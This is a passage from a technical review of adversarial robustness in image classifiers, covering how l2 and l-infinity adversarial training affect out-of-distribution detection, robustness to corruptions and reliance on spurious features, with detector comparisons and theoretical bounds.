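The order reverses when the attacks are compared by Euclidean length. Each input image has 150,528 values (224 by 224 pixels in three color channels), so an l-infinity attack of size 2/255 can have a Euclidean length of up to about 3.04. The network trained on this attack has an AUROC of 0.834, compared with 0.799 for the network trained on l2 attacks of size 3. This supports the suspicion that RobustBench's l2 models detect unknown images better than its l-infinity models mainly because the usual l2 attack on CIFAR-10 is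 weaker.

Among the adversarially trained networks, those with higher calibration error tended to have lower AUROC (a rank correlation of −0.33), but the other families of recipes showed little or no such link. Even in that group, better calibration did not always come with a higher AUROC. The network trained at 0.5/255 had a calibration error of 1.2%, compared with 3.5% for the network trained without attacks, but it had the lower AUROC.

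### Why the detector matters

Detectors differ in which part of the network they use. Maximum softmax probability uses only the final output. The k-nearest-neighbours detector (KNN) takes the features from the layer before the output and measures their distance from the features of training images. An unknown image should be far from all of them, whatever class the network predicts. GRAM calculates how strongly pairs of features occur together in layers throughout the network and checks whether these values are normal for the predicted class.

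Krumpl and colleagues compared the three on known images that the network classified correctly and on those it misclassified. The figures are AUROCs averaged over the 56 networks and the four groups of unknown images.

| Detector | Correct images against unknown ones | Misclassified images against unknown ones | Correct images against misclassified ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.907 | 0.677 | 0.848 |
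| KNN | 0.891 | 0.840 | 0.632 |
| GRAM | 0.897 | 0.897 | 0.500 |

Maximum softmax probability is good at detecting the network's misclassifications, but this is a drawback for detecting unknown classes, because difficult images from known classes get scores similar to those of unknown images. GRAM's scores don't distinguish correct classifications from incorrect ones at all, so misclassifications don't impair its detection of unknown images.

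This matters for robust networks because they make more mistakes. The overall AUROC weights the first two columns by how often the network is right and wrong. If a is its clean accuracy,

AUROC = a × AUROC(correct images) + (1 − a) × AUROC(misclassified images).

If the values in the table stay fixed while clean accuracy falls from 75.9% to 63.9%, as it did with l-infinity training at 4/255, the overall AUROC drops by 0.028 for maximum softmax probability, by 0.006 for KNN and not at all for GRAM. Lower accuracy therefore lowers the overall AUROC more for maximum softmax probability than for the other two, even if the network separates each kind of known image from unknown ones as well as before.

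But the additional mistakes are too few to explain most of the 0.086 drop in average AUROC over all detectors between those two networks. Krumpl and colleagues found the same rise and fall when they counted only the correctly classified images, so strong adversarial training must make even those harder to separate from unknown ones.

Below the baseline accuracy, AUROC rose steeply with accuracy for maximum softmax probability and only modestly for KNN. Above it, performance hardly fell for GRAM but fell a lot for SCALE, a detector that amplifies the network's internal activations by an amount that depends on how concentrated they are. SCALE still had the best average rank over the 56 networks (5.2 out of 21), but it works best with ordinary training. GRAM's average rank was 6.5, and its AUROC was on average only 1.7 points lower than on the baseline network.

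Krumpl and colleagues ran an analysis of variance to see where the differences in AUROC come from. The group of unknown images accounted for 34% of the variation, the network alone for 10% and the detector alone for 7%. The pairing of network and detector accounted for another 21%, meaning that a detector did better or worse on a particular network than the averages for each would predict. With over a thousand pairings, some of that 21% must be noise, but based on the study's test statistics, noise should contribute only about 2.5 percentage points. Leaving out the near group, on which all detectors struggle, raised the share due to pairing to about a third.

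RobustBench's conclusion that l-infinity models are worse at detection probably doesn't depend on its choice of score, since strong l-infinity training also lowered the average over 21 detectors. The size of the deficit probably does depend on the score, because maximum softmax probability is among the scores that degrade most when accuracy falls. Small differences between robust models are even less reliable. If the pairing of network and detector explains twice as much variation as the network itself, two models with similar AUROCs could easily swap ranks under KNN or GRAM.

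### Using robustness to detect unknown images

Robustness could also help detection, if a network's confidence is harder to shake on known images than on unknown ones. Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection*, build a method called PRO on this idea. PRO takes an existing score g, such as the maximum softmax probability, and replaces it with the lowest value that a small change to the image can produce:

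g*(x) = min over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of g(x + δ).

In practice, it takes up to seven small gradient steps to try to lower the score and keeps the lowest value it finds. If known images lose little confidence and unknown images lose a lot, the two groups become easier to tell apart. ODIN instead alters images to raise confidence. Chen and colleagues argue that this makes unknown images that resemble known ones even harder to detect.

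Their theoretical argument gives a lower bound on the scores of known images. Suppose that adversarial training has brought the average worst-case cross-entropy loss on known images below some value B. If p is the probability of the true class, the average of log p under attack is above −B. By Jensen's inequality, the average of p itself is then above exp(−B). This leads to

E_known [ min over δ of p_max(x + δ) ] > exp(−B),

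where p_max is the maximum softmax probability. The proof assumes that the top class is always the true class, which is false for many images under attack. But the bound doesn't need this assumption, because the highest probability can never be lower than the probability of the true class.

More seriously, the bound is weak for realistic networks. If an attack changes the network's answer, the true class has a probability of at most 1/2, and the loss is at least 0.69. A network with 55% robust accuracy therefore has an average worst-case loss of at least 0.31, so the highest average confidence the bound can guarantee is 0.73. The bound also covers only known images, while PRO works only if unknown images lose more confidence than known ones. Chen and colleagues argue that they will, because training gives a network no reason to be stable on images it never sees. They also measured larger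 drops on unknown images in CIFAR-10 networks, including ones without adversarial training.

The table shows their AUROCs on CIFAR-10, averaged over six sets of unknown images. The GEN score uses several of the highest class probabilities instead of just the top one.

| CIFAR-10 network | Maximum softmax probability | With PRO | GEN | With PRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-18 | 0.898 | 0.901 | 0.903 | 0.918 |
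| LRR (pruned network) | 0.916 | 0.916 | 0.921 | 0.950 |
| LRR-CARD-Deck (pruned ensemble) | 0.935 | 0.937 | 0.937 | 0.941 |
| Binary-CARD-Deck (pruned ensemble) | 0.922 | 0.918 | 0.926 | 0.927 |
| AugMix ResNeXt | 0.923 | 0.923 | 0.932 | 0.934 |

The paper's headline result comes from the LRR network. At a threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images, maximum softmax probability also accepted 45% of CIFAR-100 images, and PRO reduced this to 31%. Combined with GEN, PRO beat all the other detectors on this network, including KNN (0.933). On the other three robust networks, it changed the average AUROC by less than 0.005, sometimes lowering it.

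These results provide little evidence about l2 or l-infinity training. Chen and colleagues took their robust models mainly from RobustBench's leaderboard for corruptions. They describe the LRR network as adversarially trained, but LRR stands for learning rate rewinding, a pruning method. The LRR-CARD-Deck ensemble appears to be the one in which Li and colleagues found almost no robustness to l-infinity attacks. A fair test of PRO's central idea would use networks that resist worst-case attacks.

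On ImageNet, PRO raised the AUROC of maximum softmax probability by less than 0.01 for a standard network and slightly lowered the AUROC of GEN. Chen and colleagues found that confidence on known images becomes less stable as the number of classes grows, which leaves a smaller difference between known and unknown images for PRO to use.

*AdaSCALE* (Regmi, 2026) applies a similar idea to a network's internal activations. It slightly changes the 5% of pixel values with the least influence on the predicted class, then measures how far the network's strongest activations move. They tend to move more for unknown images. Like SCALE, it then amplifies each image's activations, but it amplifies them less if they moved a lot, so that images likely to be unknown get lower scores.

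Regmi also tested one adversarially trained ResNet-50. On unknown images similar to ImageNet's classes, AdaSCALE's AUROC was 0.807 with this network and 0.790 with a standard ResNet-50. On less similar images, it was 0.954, compared with 0.961 for the standard network. SCALE's AUROC followed the same pattern, rising by 0.019 on the similar images and falling by 0.010 on the others.

The attack size was only 0.05, and the paper doesn't name the norm. If the norm was l2, the network is barely robust. In Krumpl and colleagues' study, the network trained on l2 attacks of this size had almost exactly the same average AUROC as the one trained without attacks. AdaSCALE's good result therefore doesn't show whether the method would work on a strongly robust network.

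### Attacks on the detector itself

A detector that works well on ordinary images may still be easy to fool. An attacker can alter an in-distribution image so that the detector rejects it, or an out-of-distribution image so that the detector accepts it. The detectors described here use the classifier's outputs or features, so adversarially training the classifier might protect them too.

In *HALO*, Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025) use a two-dimensional example to show why it may not. Two squares in the middle of the plane contain the two known classes, and two more, at the upper left and lower right, contain unknown points. An attacker can move any point by a fixed l-infinity distance. The squares are far enough apart that a perfect defence exists, so any failure must come from the training.

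A small network was trained on this task in four ways. All four versions learned to classify the known points and to give both classes equal probability on the unknown ones. The detector accepted a point as known if the network's top probability was above 0.9.

- With no further training, the network was perfect on unaltered points, but attacks could change both its classifications and its detection decisions.
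- With an added penalty for changes in output around known points, as in TRADES, every reachable point near the known squares got the right class. Some points near the unknown squares still passed as known.
- With the penalty around unknown points only, the reverse happened. The detector caught altered unknown points, but attacks on known points succeeded.
- With the penalty around both, classification and detection withstood every permitted change.

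The second network fails because robust classification constrains it only near known points. The region of high confidence can therefore extend almost to the unknown squares, so a small step from one of them is enough to enter it.

HALO applies the fourth approach to images. Its training objective is

E_known [ L(x, y) + β max over δ of KL(f(x), f(x + δ)) + γ L(x̃, ỹ) ] + η E_unknown [ KL(f(x), u) + β max over δ of KL(f(x), f(x + δ)) ].

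Here f(x) is the list of class probabilities, u gives every class the same probability, and KL measures how much two lists differ. The two terms with β penalise changes in output under attack, around known and unknown training images respectively. The term with γ comes from HAT, the method for reducing the loss of clean accuracy. It trains the network to give x̃, an image altered by twice the attack's perturbation, the label that a standard network gives to the attacked image. This discourages the network from being stable over a wider area than necessary.

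Lyons Keenan and colleagues compared HALO with six other methods, using ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, with l-infinity attacks of size 8/255. The table shows five of the seven methods, with AUROC averaged over six sets of unknown images. Outlier exposure and ALOE, like RATIO, train the model to give every class equal probability on unknown images, while ATOM adds an extra class for them.

| Method | Attacked images in training | No attack | Known images attacked | Unknown images attacked | Both attacked |
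|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | none | 0.966 | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.000 |
| ATOM | unknown | 0.967 | 0.095 | 0.646 | 0.005 |
| TRADES | known | 0.720 | 0.576 | 0.605 | 0.461 |
| ALOE | both | 0.765 | 0.531 | 0.590 | 0.359 |
| HALO | both | 0.911 | 0.778 | 0.796 | 0.618 |

An AUROC near zero means the attack has reversed the ranking, so almost every unknown image scores as more familiar than almost every known one. Outlier exposure therefore gives excellent detection on ordinary images and none under attack. Like the third network in the two-dimensional example, ATOM has some resistance to attacks on unknown images but hardly any to attacks on known ones.

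TRADES fits the example less well. Attacks on unknown images lower its AUROC by only 0.115, the same as for HALO, although it trains only on known images and so should be very vulnerable to these attacks. Stability around known images seems to carry over considerably to unknown ones, perhaps because real images of different classes share many features, while the squares on the plane are separate. TRADES is weak as a detector mainly because its AUROC is only 0.720 before the attack, compared with 0.911 for HALO.

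This carry-over hurts PRO, which relies on unknown images remaining unstable. HALO trains the network to be stable on unknown images, so it would presumably hurt PRO even more.

ALOE is further evidence that results depend on more than which images are attacked in training. It trains on attacks against both known and unknown images, but did worse than TRADES under every kind of attack. One difference is that ALOE trains only on attacked images, while TRADES and HALO keep a separate loss term for unaltered ones. This may not fully explain the gap, and ALOE's results vary widely between papers.

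HALO's average lead over the best other robust method on each unknown set was 3.2 points of AUROC without an attack, 9.0 when the attacker altered known images, 6.8 when the attacker altered unknown images and 5.4 when the attacker altered both. HALO scored lower only on MNIST. When both kinds of image were attacked there, HALO had an AUROC of 0.771, compared with 0.955 for ATD, which trains a separate detection network.

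HALO still did slightly worse than guessing (AUROC 0.489) when the unknown images came from CIFAR-100 and the attacker could alter both known and unknown images. It also detected unaltered CIFAR-100 images less well than outlier exposure did (0.834 against 0.906). The weight β controls part of this trade-off. Raising it from 3 to 6 made the detector more robust when both kinds of image were attacked but less robust when only one was, probably because it had become worse at detecting unaltered images.

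## Theoretical accounts of when the correlations hold

In experiments, adversarial training helps most with noise, hurts performance in fog, and makes most l2 networks more dependent on backgrounds. Two mathematical arguments imply that robust models should do better under distribution shift, and a third implies that they should do worse. All three can be correct because they concern different kinds of shift.

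### Noise and the nearest error

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start from a linear classifier, whose decision boundary is flat. Suppose an image lies on the correct side of the boundary, at Euclidean distance t. Now add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can carry the image across. Gaussian noise is the same in every direction, so this part is also Gaussian with standard deviation σ. The error rate μ is the probability that it exceeds t:

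μ = Φ(−t/σ), and therefore t = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Each quantity fixes the other. If a linear classifier gets 1% of noisy versions wrong at σ = 0.1, its nearest error is 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23, away. On CIFAR-10, noise of this strength has a Euclidean length of about 5.54, so the nearest error is 24 times closer than a typical noisy image. Random noise in 3,072 dimensions runs almost parallel to any given boundary, while an attacker heads straight for it.

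This helps explain why l2 training with attacks of norm only 0.1 improves accuracy on much larger corruptions. By the same formula, when the boundary is 0.1 away, noise with σ = 0.043 causes a 1% error rate, and that noise has an l2 norm of about 2.4.

The formula is less informative about l-infinity robustness. For a linear classifier with weights w, the l-infinity distance to the boundary is t‖w‖₂/‖w‖₁. With t = 0.23, this distance ranges from about 1/255, if the weights are spread evenly over the image, to 59/255, if a single value decides the class.

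Neural networks have curved decision boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked how well the formula fits them. For each test image, they found the noise level at which a network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used PGD to look for the nearest error. For most images, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the distance to that error was close to the linear prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors further away than predicted. Single images can also deviate a lot. An ImageNet network mistook 0.1% of the noisy copies of one picture for a miniature poodle at σ = 0.08, which by the formula puts the nearest such error at a distance of 0.246. One attack found a miniature poodle error at 0.189, but another found an error at 0.024 in which the network mistook the picture for a different class.

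A related theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, holds for a boundary of any shape. If a fraction μ of an image's noisy versions are errors, and μ is below 1/2, then at least half of the noisy versions lie within −σ Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. The median distance to an error reaches this limit when the boundary is flat. For the median noisy image at σ = 0.1 to be more than 0.5 from any error, the error rate in noise must be below Φ(−5), or about one in 3.5 million. The five networks that Ford and colleagues tested were already close to the distance limit, so they could become much more robust around noisy images only by making fewer errors in noise.

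However, the theorem applies to attacks on noisy images, whereas robust accuracy is usually measured with attacks on clean ones. A classifier that is right everywhere within 0.5 of each clean image and wrong everywhere else would have perfect l2 robustness at the usual budget but fail on nearly every noisy image at σ = 0.1. Ford and colleagues found a less extreme case in practice, where an adversarially trained MNIST network resisted small perturbations better than a standard network but did no better on noisy images.

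In their other tests, the two kinds of robustness did correlate. Training on noise moderately improved adversarial robustness, and several published defences that had only made gradients useless to attackers did not improve robustness to noise. Testing a new defence on noisy images is therefore an easy way to catch false claims of robustness.

The argument does not extend to fog, because fog changes an image in a preferred direction, lightening all of it and reducing its contrast. If v is the change that fog makes, a linear classifier's score changes by the inner product of w and v, which depends on the angle between them. Mild fog moves a CIFAR-10 image by 2.81 on average. A movement of that size has no effect on the score if it runs along the boundary, but if it runs straight towards the boundary, it can cross one 12 times as far away as 0.23. Knowing t doesn't tell us which will happen.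 In Ford and colleagues' tests, adversarial training lowered accuracy under the heaviest loss of contrast from 85% to 55%.

A new background is also a large change in a particular direction. Because backgrounds correlate with classes in the training data, a trained classifier's weights probably point partly in that direction.

### Distributions close to the training data

Another argument covers every kind of shift, provided that it is small. It measures the distance between two distributions by how far one must move the images of one to turn it into the other. This is called transport distance or Wasserstein distance. In its strictest form, W∞, it is the smallest r for which one can pair the images of the two distributions so that no pair is more than r apart. If every image keeps its label when it moves, then

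max over Q with W∞(P, Q) ≤ r of E_Q [ L(θ, x, y) ] = E_P [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where P is the original distribution and Q the shifted one. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) gives this result for any norm and credits it to Gao and colleagues. The reasoning is short. Every permitted Q comes from moving each image by at most r, so its loss can't exceed the right-hand side. Moving each image to its own worst point produces a Q that reaches it.

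Adversarial training is designed to minimise the right-hand side. If the loss counts mistakes, a model's true robust accuracy at r equals its lowest accuracy on any distribution within r of the original. A model with 70% robust accuracy at an l2 budget of 0.5 therefore has at least 70% accuracy on every distribution within 0.5 of the original.

Yi, Hou and colleagues (2021), in *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training*, extend this to models that learn from a limited number of images. Let ε be the average, over the training images, of the largest change in loss that an l-infinity perturbation of size 2r can cause. With probability 1 − α, the gap between the training loss and the worst loss within transport distance r is at most

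ε + M √( [ (2d)^(2D/r² + 1) · log 2 + 2 log(1/α) ] / n ),

where M is the largest possible loss, n the number of training images, d the number of values per image and D the largest l1 distance between two images (the sum of the differences over all their values).

For CIFAR-10, this bound is too loose to be useful. With 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, the square root falls below 1 only if r² exceeds about 7D. Two images that differ by an average of 0.1 per value have an l1 distance of 307, so r would have to exceed 46, but no value can change by more than 1. The looseness doesn't matter much in practice, because one can estimate a finished model's robust accuracy on test images and apply the exact result.

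A more serious limitation of the exact result is that most shifts are too large. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (Kireev et al.) lists the average l2 distance between clean and corrupted images for all 75 combinations of corruption and strength in CIFAR-10-C. Only the mildest defocus blur, at 0.43, is below the usual l2 budget of 0.5, and the next smallest distance is 1.06. These figures are upper bounds on the average distance the images must be moved, because pairing clean and corrupted images differently might give a smaller average. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds give no guarantee for ImageNet-R, since most pixels differ between a photograph and a cartoon.

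Limiting the average distance instead of the maximum doesn't help, because a few images may then move very far. Yi and colleagues' second theorem uses the root-mean-square distance and requires robustness at a radius of 2r/ε. For r = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, that radius is 10, twenty times the usual l2 budget. They point out that as ε approaches zero, the region grows to cover all the data, so the model must give almost the same output for every image.

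Euclidean distance is also a poor measure of how hard a shift is. In Kireev and colleagues' data, the strongest brightening moves images further from the originals than the strongest fog does (12.95 against 10.20), yet networks lose far more accuracy in fog. As elastic distortion gets stronger, the average distance from the originals falls from 7.37 to 4.76.

Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, address both problems. Earlier guarantees of this kind often relied on a limit to how fast a network's output can change, and for deep networks that limit is extremely large. Kumar and colleagues instead add random noise to each image before the network classifies it. Two images a short distance apart then produce overlapping clouds of noisy inputs, so the network must treat them similarly. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, a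 shift with an average distance of ε changes accuracy by at most

erf( ε / (2√2 σ) ) = 2Φ( ε / 2σ ) − 1.

At σ = 0.5, already heavy noise, a shift of 0.5 can lower accuracy by up to 38 percentage points. For mild fog, with a distance of 2.81, the limit is 99.5 points, which is practically no guarantee.

Results are much better when the distance measure suits the shift. For colour shifts, Kumar and colleagues measure how much the strength of the red, green and blue channels changes, and randomise the colours instead of the pixel values. One version, which keeps a single randomly chosen channel, has a guaranteed accuracy of 87.1% on CIFAR-10 however large the colour shift. But the shift has to be described mathematically in advance, and Kumar and colleagues leave weather shifts to future work.

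### How the transport argument compares with results

The transport argument gives a lower bound on accuracy, so a model can do far better than the bound. For example, the pruned ensemble at the top of RobustBench's corruption leaderboard has a guaranteed accuracy of only about 1% on nearby distributions. High robust accuracy is sufficient but not necessary for good performance under a very small shift, and it guarantees nothing under a larger one.

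Yi and colleagues offer their experiments as support for the theory. They trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 and tested it on images corrupted at the highest strength. Average accuracy was 57.8% with standard training, 71.0% with l2 training and 73.8% with l-infinity training. Their l2 attack was probably weak, since the l2 network was as accurate on clean images as the standard one, so the results aren't good evidence that l-infinity training is better than l2 training. On fog, the order reversed, with 67.0% for standard training, 51.1% for l2 and 41.0% for l-infinity.

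These corruptions lie well outside the range in which the theorems apply, so neither the average gain nor the loss in fog is evidence for or against the theorems. Yi and colleagues suspect that fog, brightening and reduced contrast rescale the adversarial perturbation, an explanation close to the loss-of-contrast one.

On ImageNet-C, they report an increase from 15.0% to 36.3% with l2 training, whereas other researchers found small or negative effects. The likely reason is their low baseline. RobustBench lists 39.5% for a standard ResNet-50, and a ResNet-34 should not be 24 points worse.

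Adversarial training often fails to improve accuracy under larger shifts, where there is no guarantee that it will. Kireev and colleagues tested their networks on the part of ImageNet-A that shares classes with ImageNet-100. Accuracy was 5.9% with standard training, 5.5% with l2 training and 5.0% with l-infinity training.

### Why l2 training can favour a spurious feature

Moayeri and colleagues derive the opposite prediction from linear regression. A model predicts a number Y from a list of features X, using weights θ. Some features are core, meaning that Y depends on them, and the others are spurious, meaning that they only correlate with the core ones. An attacker may change the features by any δ with ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε, which changes the prediction by the inner product of δ and θ. By Hölder's inequality, the largest such change is ε‖θ‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The attacker can always choose the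 sign that makes the existing error worse, so the adversarial loss is

E [ ( |Y − ⟨X, θ⟩| + ε‖θ‖_q )² ].

For Gaussian data, this equals

(1 − 2/π) σ_θ² + ( √(2/π) σ_θ + ε‖θ‖_q )²,

where σ_θ² is the ordinary mean squared error. Adversarial training therefore amounts to ordinary regression with a penalty on large weights. The norm in the penalty is the dual of the attack's norm. For l2 attacks, it is the l2 norm of the weights. For l-infinity attacks, it is their l1 norm, the sum of their absolute values, because the attacker can change every feature by the full ε at once.

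Suppose a linear model has one core feature, equal to Y, and one spurious feature that is nearly identical to it. The weights (1, 0) use only the core feature, while (1/2, 1/2) use both equally, and the two give almost the same predictions on the training data. Moving from the first to the second cuts the l2 norm of the weights from 1 to 0.71 but leaves the l1 norm at 1. Using both features weakens an l2 attack, because the attacker has to split a limited budget between them, but it doesn't weaken an l-infinity attack, which can change each feature by the full budget. L2 training therefore favours using the spurious feature too, while l-infinity training favours the core feature alone because it is slightly more accurate.

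This changes if the spurious feature has a larger scale. If its values are three times as large as the core feature's, it needs only a third of the weight to have the same influence, and an attack of a given size disturbs it less. All the weights in the table give nearly the same predictions on the training data.

| Scale of the spurious feature | Weights (core, spurious) | l2 norm | l1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
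| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | (1/2, 1/2) | 0.71 | 1 |
| 3 | (1/2, 1/6) | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| 3 | (1/10, 3/10) | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| 3 | (0, 1/3) | 0.33 | 0.33 |

At scale 3, splitting the prediction equally between the two features already reduces the l1 norm to 0.67, so l-infinity training now favours the spurious feature too. If the features are similar enough, l-infinity training will end at weights of (0, 1/3), with none on the core feature, whereas l2 training will end at (1/10, 3/10).

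Relying on the spurious feature increases error when the correlation breaks. If that feature has scale 1 and becomes unrelated to the core one, the model with weights (1/2, 1/2) has a mean squared error equal to half the variance of Y, while the model with weights (1, 0) still predicts almost perfectly.

Moayeri and colleagues also solved the problem numerically for two core and three spurious features that were correlated but not identical. Larger l1 and l2 attacks increased the reliance on spurious features, but l-infinity attacks did so only after the researchers scaled those features up. When the researchers changed the correlations, models that used all the features lost more accuracy than models that used only the core features.

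The prediction about norms agrees with their background tests on ImageNet networks, where l2 training increased reliance on backgrounds more consistently than l-infinity training did. Another experiment supports the proposed mechanism, that a background makes a network harder to attack. They fine-tuned networks on ImageNet-9 images with backgrounds that either matched the class or were random, then attacked each network on the same kind of images it was fine-tuned on. Matching backgrounds raised accuracy for every network, and nearly always raised it more under attack than without one.

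In the linear model, Y depends only on the core features and the training data are unlimited, so standard training puts no weight on the spurious features and adversarial training can only increase that weight. Standard ImageNet networks already use backgrounds, so adversarial training can also reduce their use, as it does in some l-infinity networks. The theory can't explain this reduction.

### When l-infinity perturbations reduce the reliance

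*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, from January 2026, drops the assumption that the core feature alone predicts the class perfectly. The task is binary classification with a linear classifier. The core feature forms one Gaussian cluster per class, and the clusters overlap. The spurious feature also forms two clusters, but an example's cluster matches its class only with probability ζ. Because the core feature doesn't always identify the right class, even standard training gives the spurious feature some weight. The paper calls a feature more separable if its clusters are further apart relative to their spread.

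Adversarial training is hard to analyse because the attack changes at every step, so the paper replaces it with two stages: train a classifier on clean data and perturb all the training data once to fool it, then train a second classifier on the perturbed data. It compares the two classifiers on balanced data, where the spurious feature matches the class half the time. The l-infinity budget is 0.01, and the l2 budget is 0.01 times the square root of the number of dimensions.

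The outcome depends on the norm, the strength of the correlation and the separability of the features:

- If the correlation is strong and the spurious feature is more separable than the core one, perturbations in either norm can lower accuracy on balanced data.
- If the correlation is moderate, l-infinity perturbations raise accuracy for a wide range of separabilities.
- If the correlation is strong but the core feature is more separable, l-infinity perturbations can still raise accuracy.

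L2 perturbations show no consistent gain. The difference arises roughly because an l-infinity perturbation weakens the core and spurious features by the same amount, so the feature with the smaller weight loses a larger share of its influence. The spurious feature has the smaller weight when the correlation is moderate or the core feature is more separable. An l2 perturbation instead mostly weakens the feature the classifier relies on most, which in those cases is the core feature.

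The effect is small in a numerical example where both features have clusters centred at 1 and −1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the spurious feature matches the class 70% of the time. The best classifier for the clean data gives the spurious feature 0.215 times the core feature's weight. This ratio is 0.181 after an l-infinity perturbation of 0.1, and 0.233 after the corresponding l2 perturbation of 0.14. Accuracy on balanced data is 83.1% for the clean classifier, 83.4% for l-infinity and 82.9% for l2. These perturbations are ten times as large as the paper's but change accuracy by only a few tenths of a point, so the analysis is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

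The main text's formula for accuracy within each group is misprinted, since it can give values above 1. The paper's plots and stated conditions are more reliable. Simulations with two-dimensional synthetic data gave similar patterns, both for the two-stage method and for ordinary adversarial training.

This could explain why l-infinity training increased reliance on backgrounds in some ImageNet networks and reduced it in others. But no one has tested this explanation, because that would require measuring how separable objects and backgrounds are in real images, which the paper describes as an unsolved problem.

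### Assumptions that fail for deep networks

Both linear analyses treat the features as given and let the attacker change each one directly, whereas a deep network computes its features from pixels, and the attacker can change only the pixels. Training can therefore alter a feature's scale, which the linear regression model treats as fixed. The features may also overlap, as Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge. For instance, an object's colour can be a spurious feature, but an attacker can't change the object's pixels without affecting its colour.

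The linear regression result also assumes unlimited training data, while real networks overfit. Ford and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 images with noise of up to σ = 0.15. Its accuracy at that noise level was 99.9% on the training images and 77.5% on the test images. More data helps close such gaps. Differences in the amount of data probably account for much of the correlation in RobustBench, but neither linear analysis includes this factor.

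None of these arguments covers OOD detection. The transport results require each image to keep its label, but an image of an unknown class has no correct label. Kumar and colleagues define the distance between two images with different labels as infinite. The bound behind the PRO detector covers only known classes. These theories therefore neither predict nor explain the poor detection by l-infinity models in RobustBench, which is an experimental finding.
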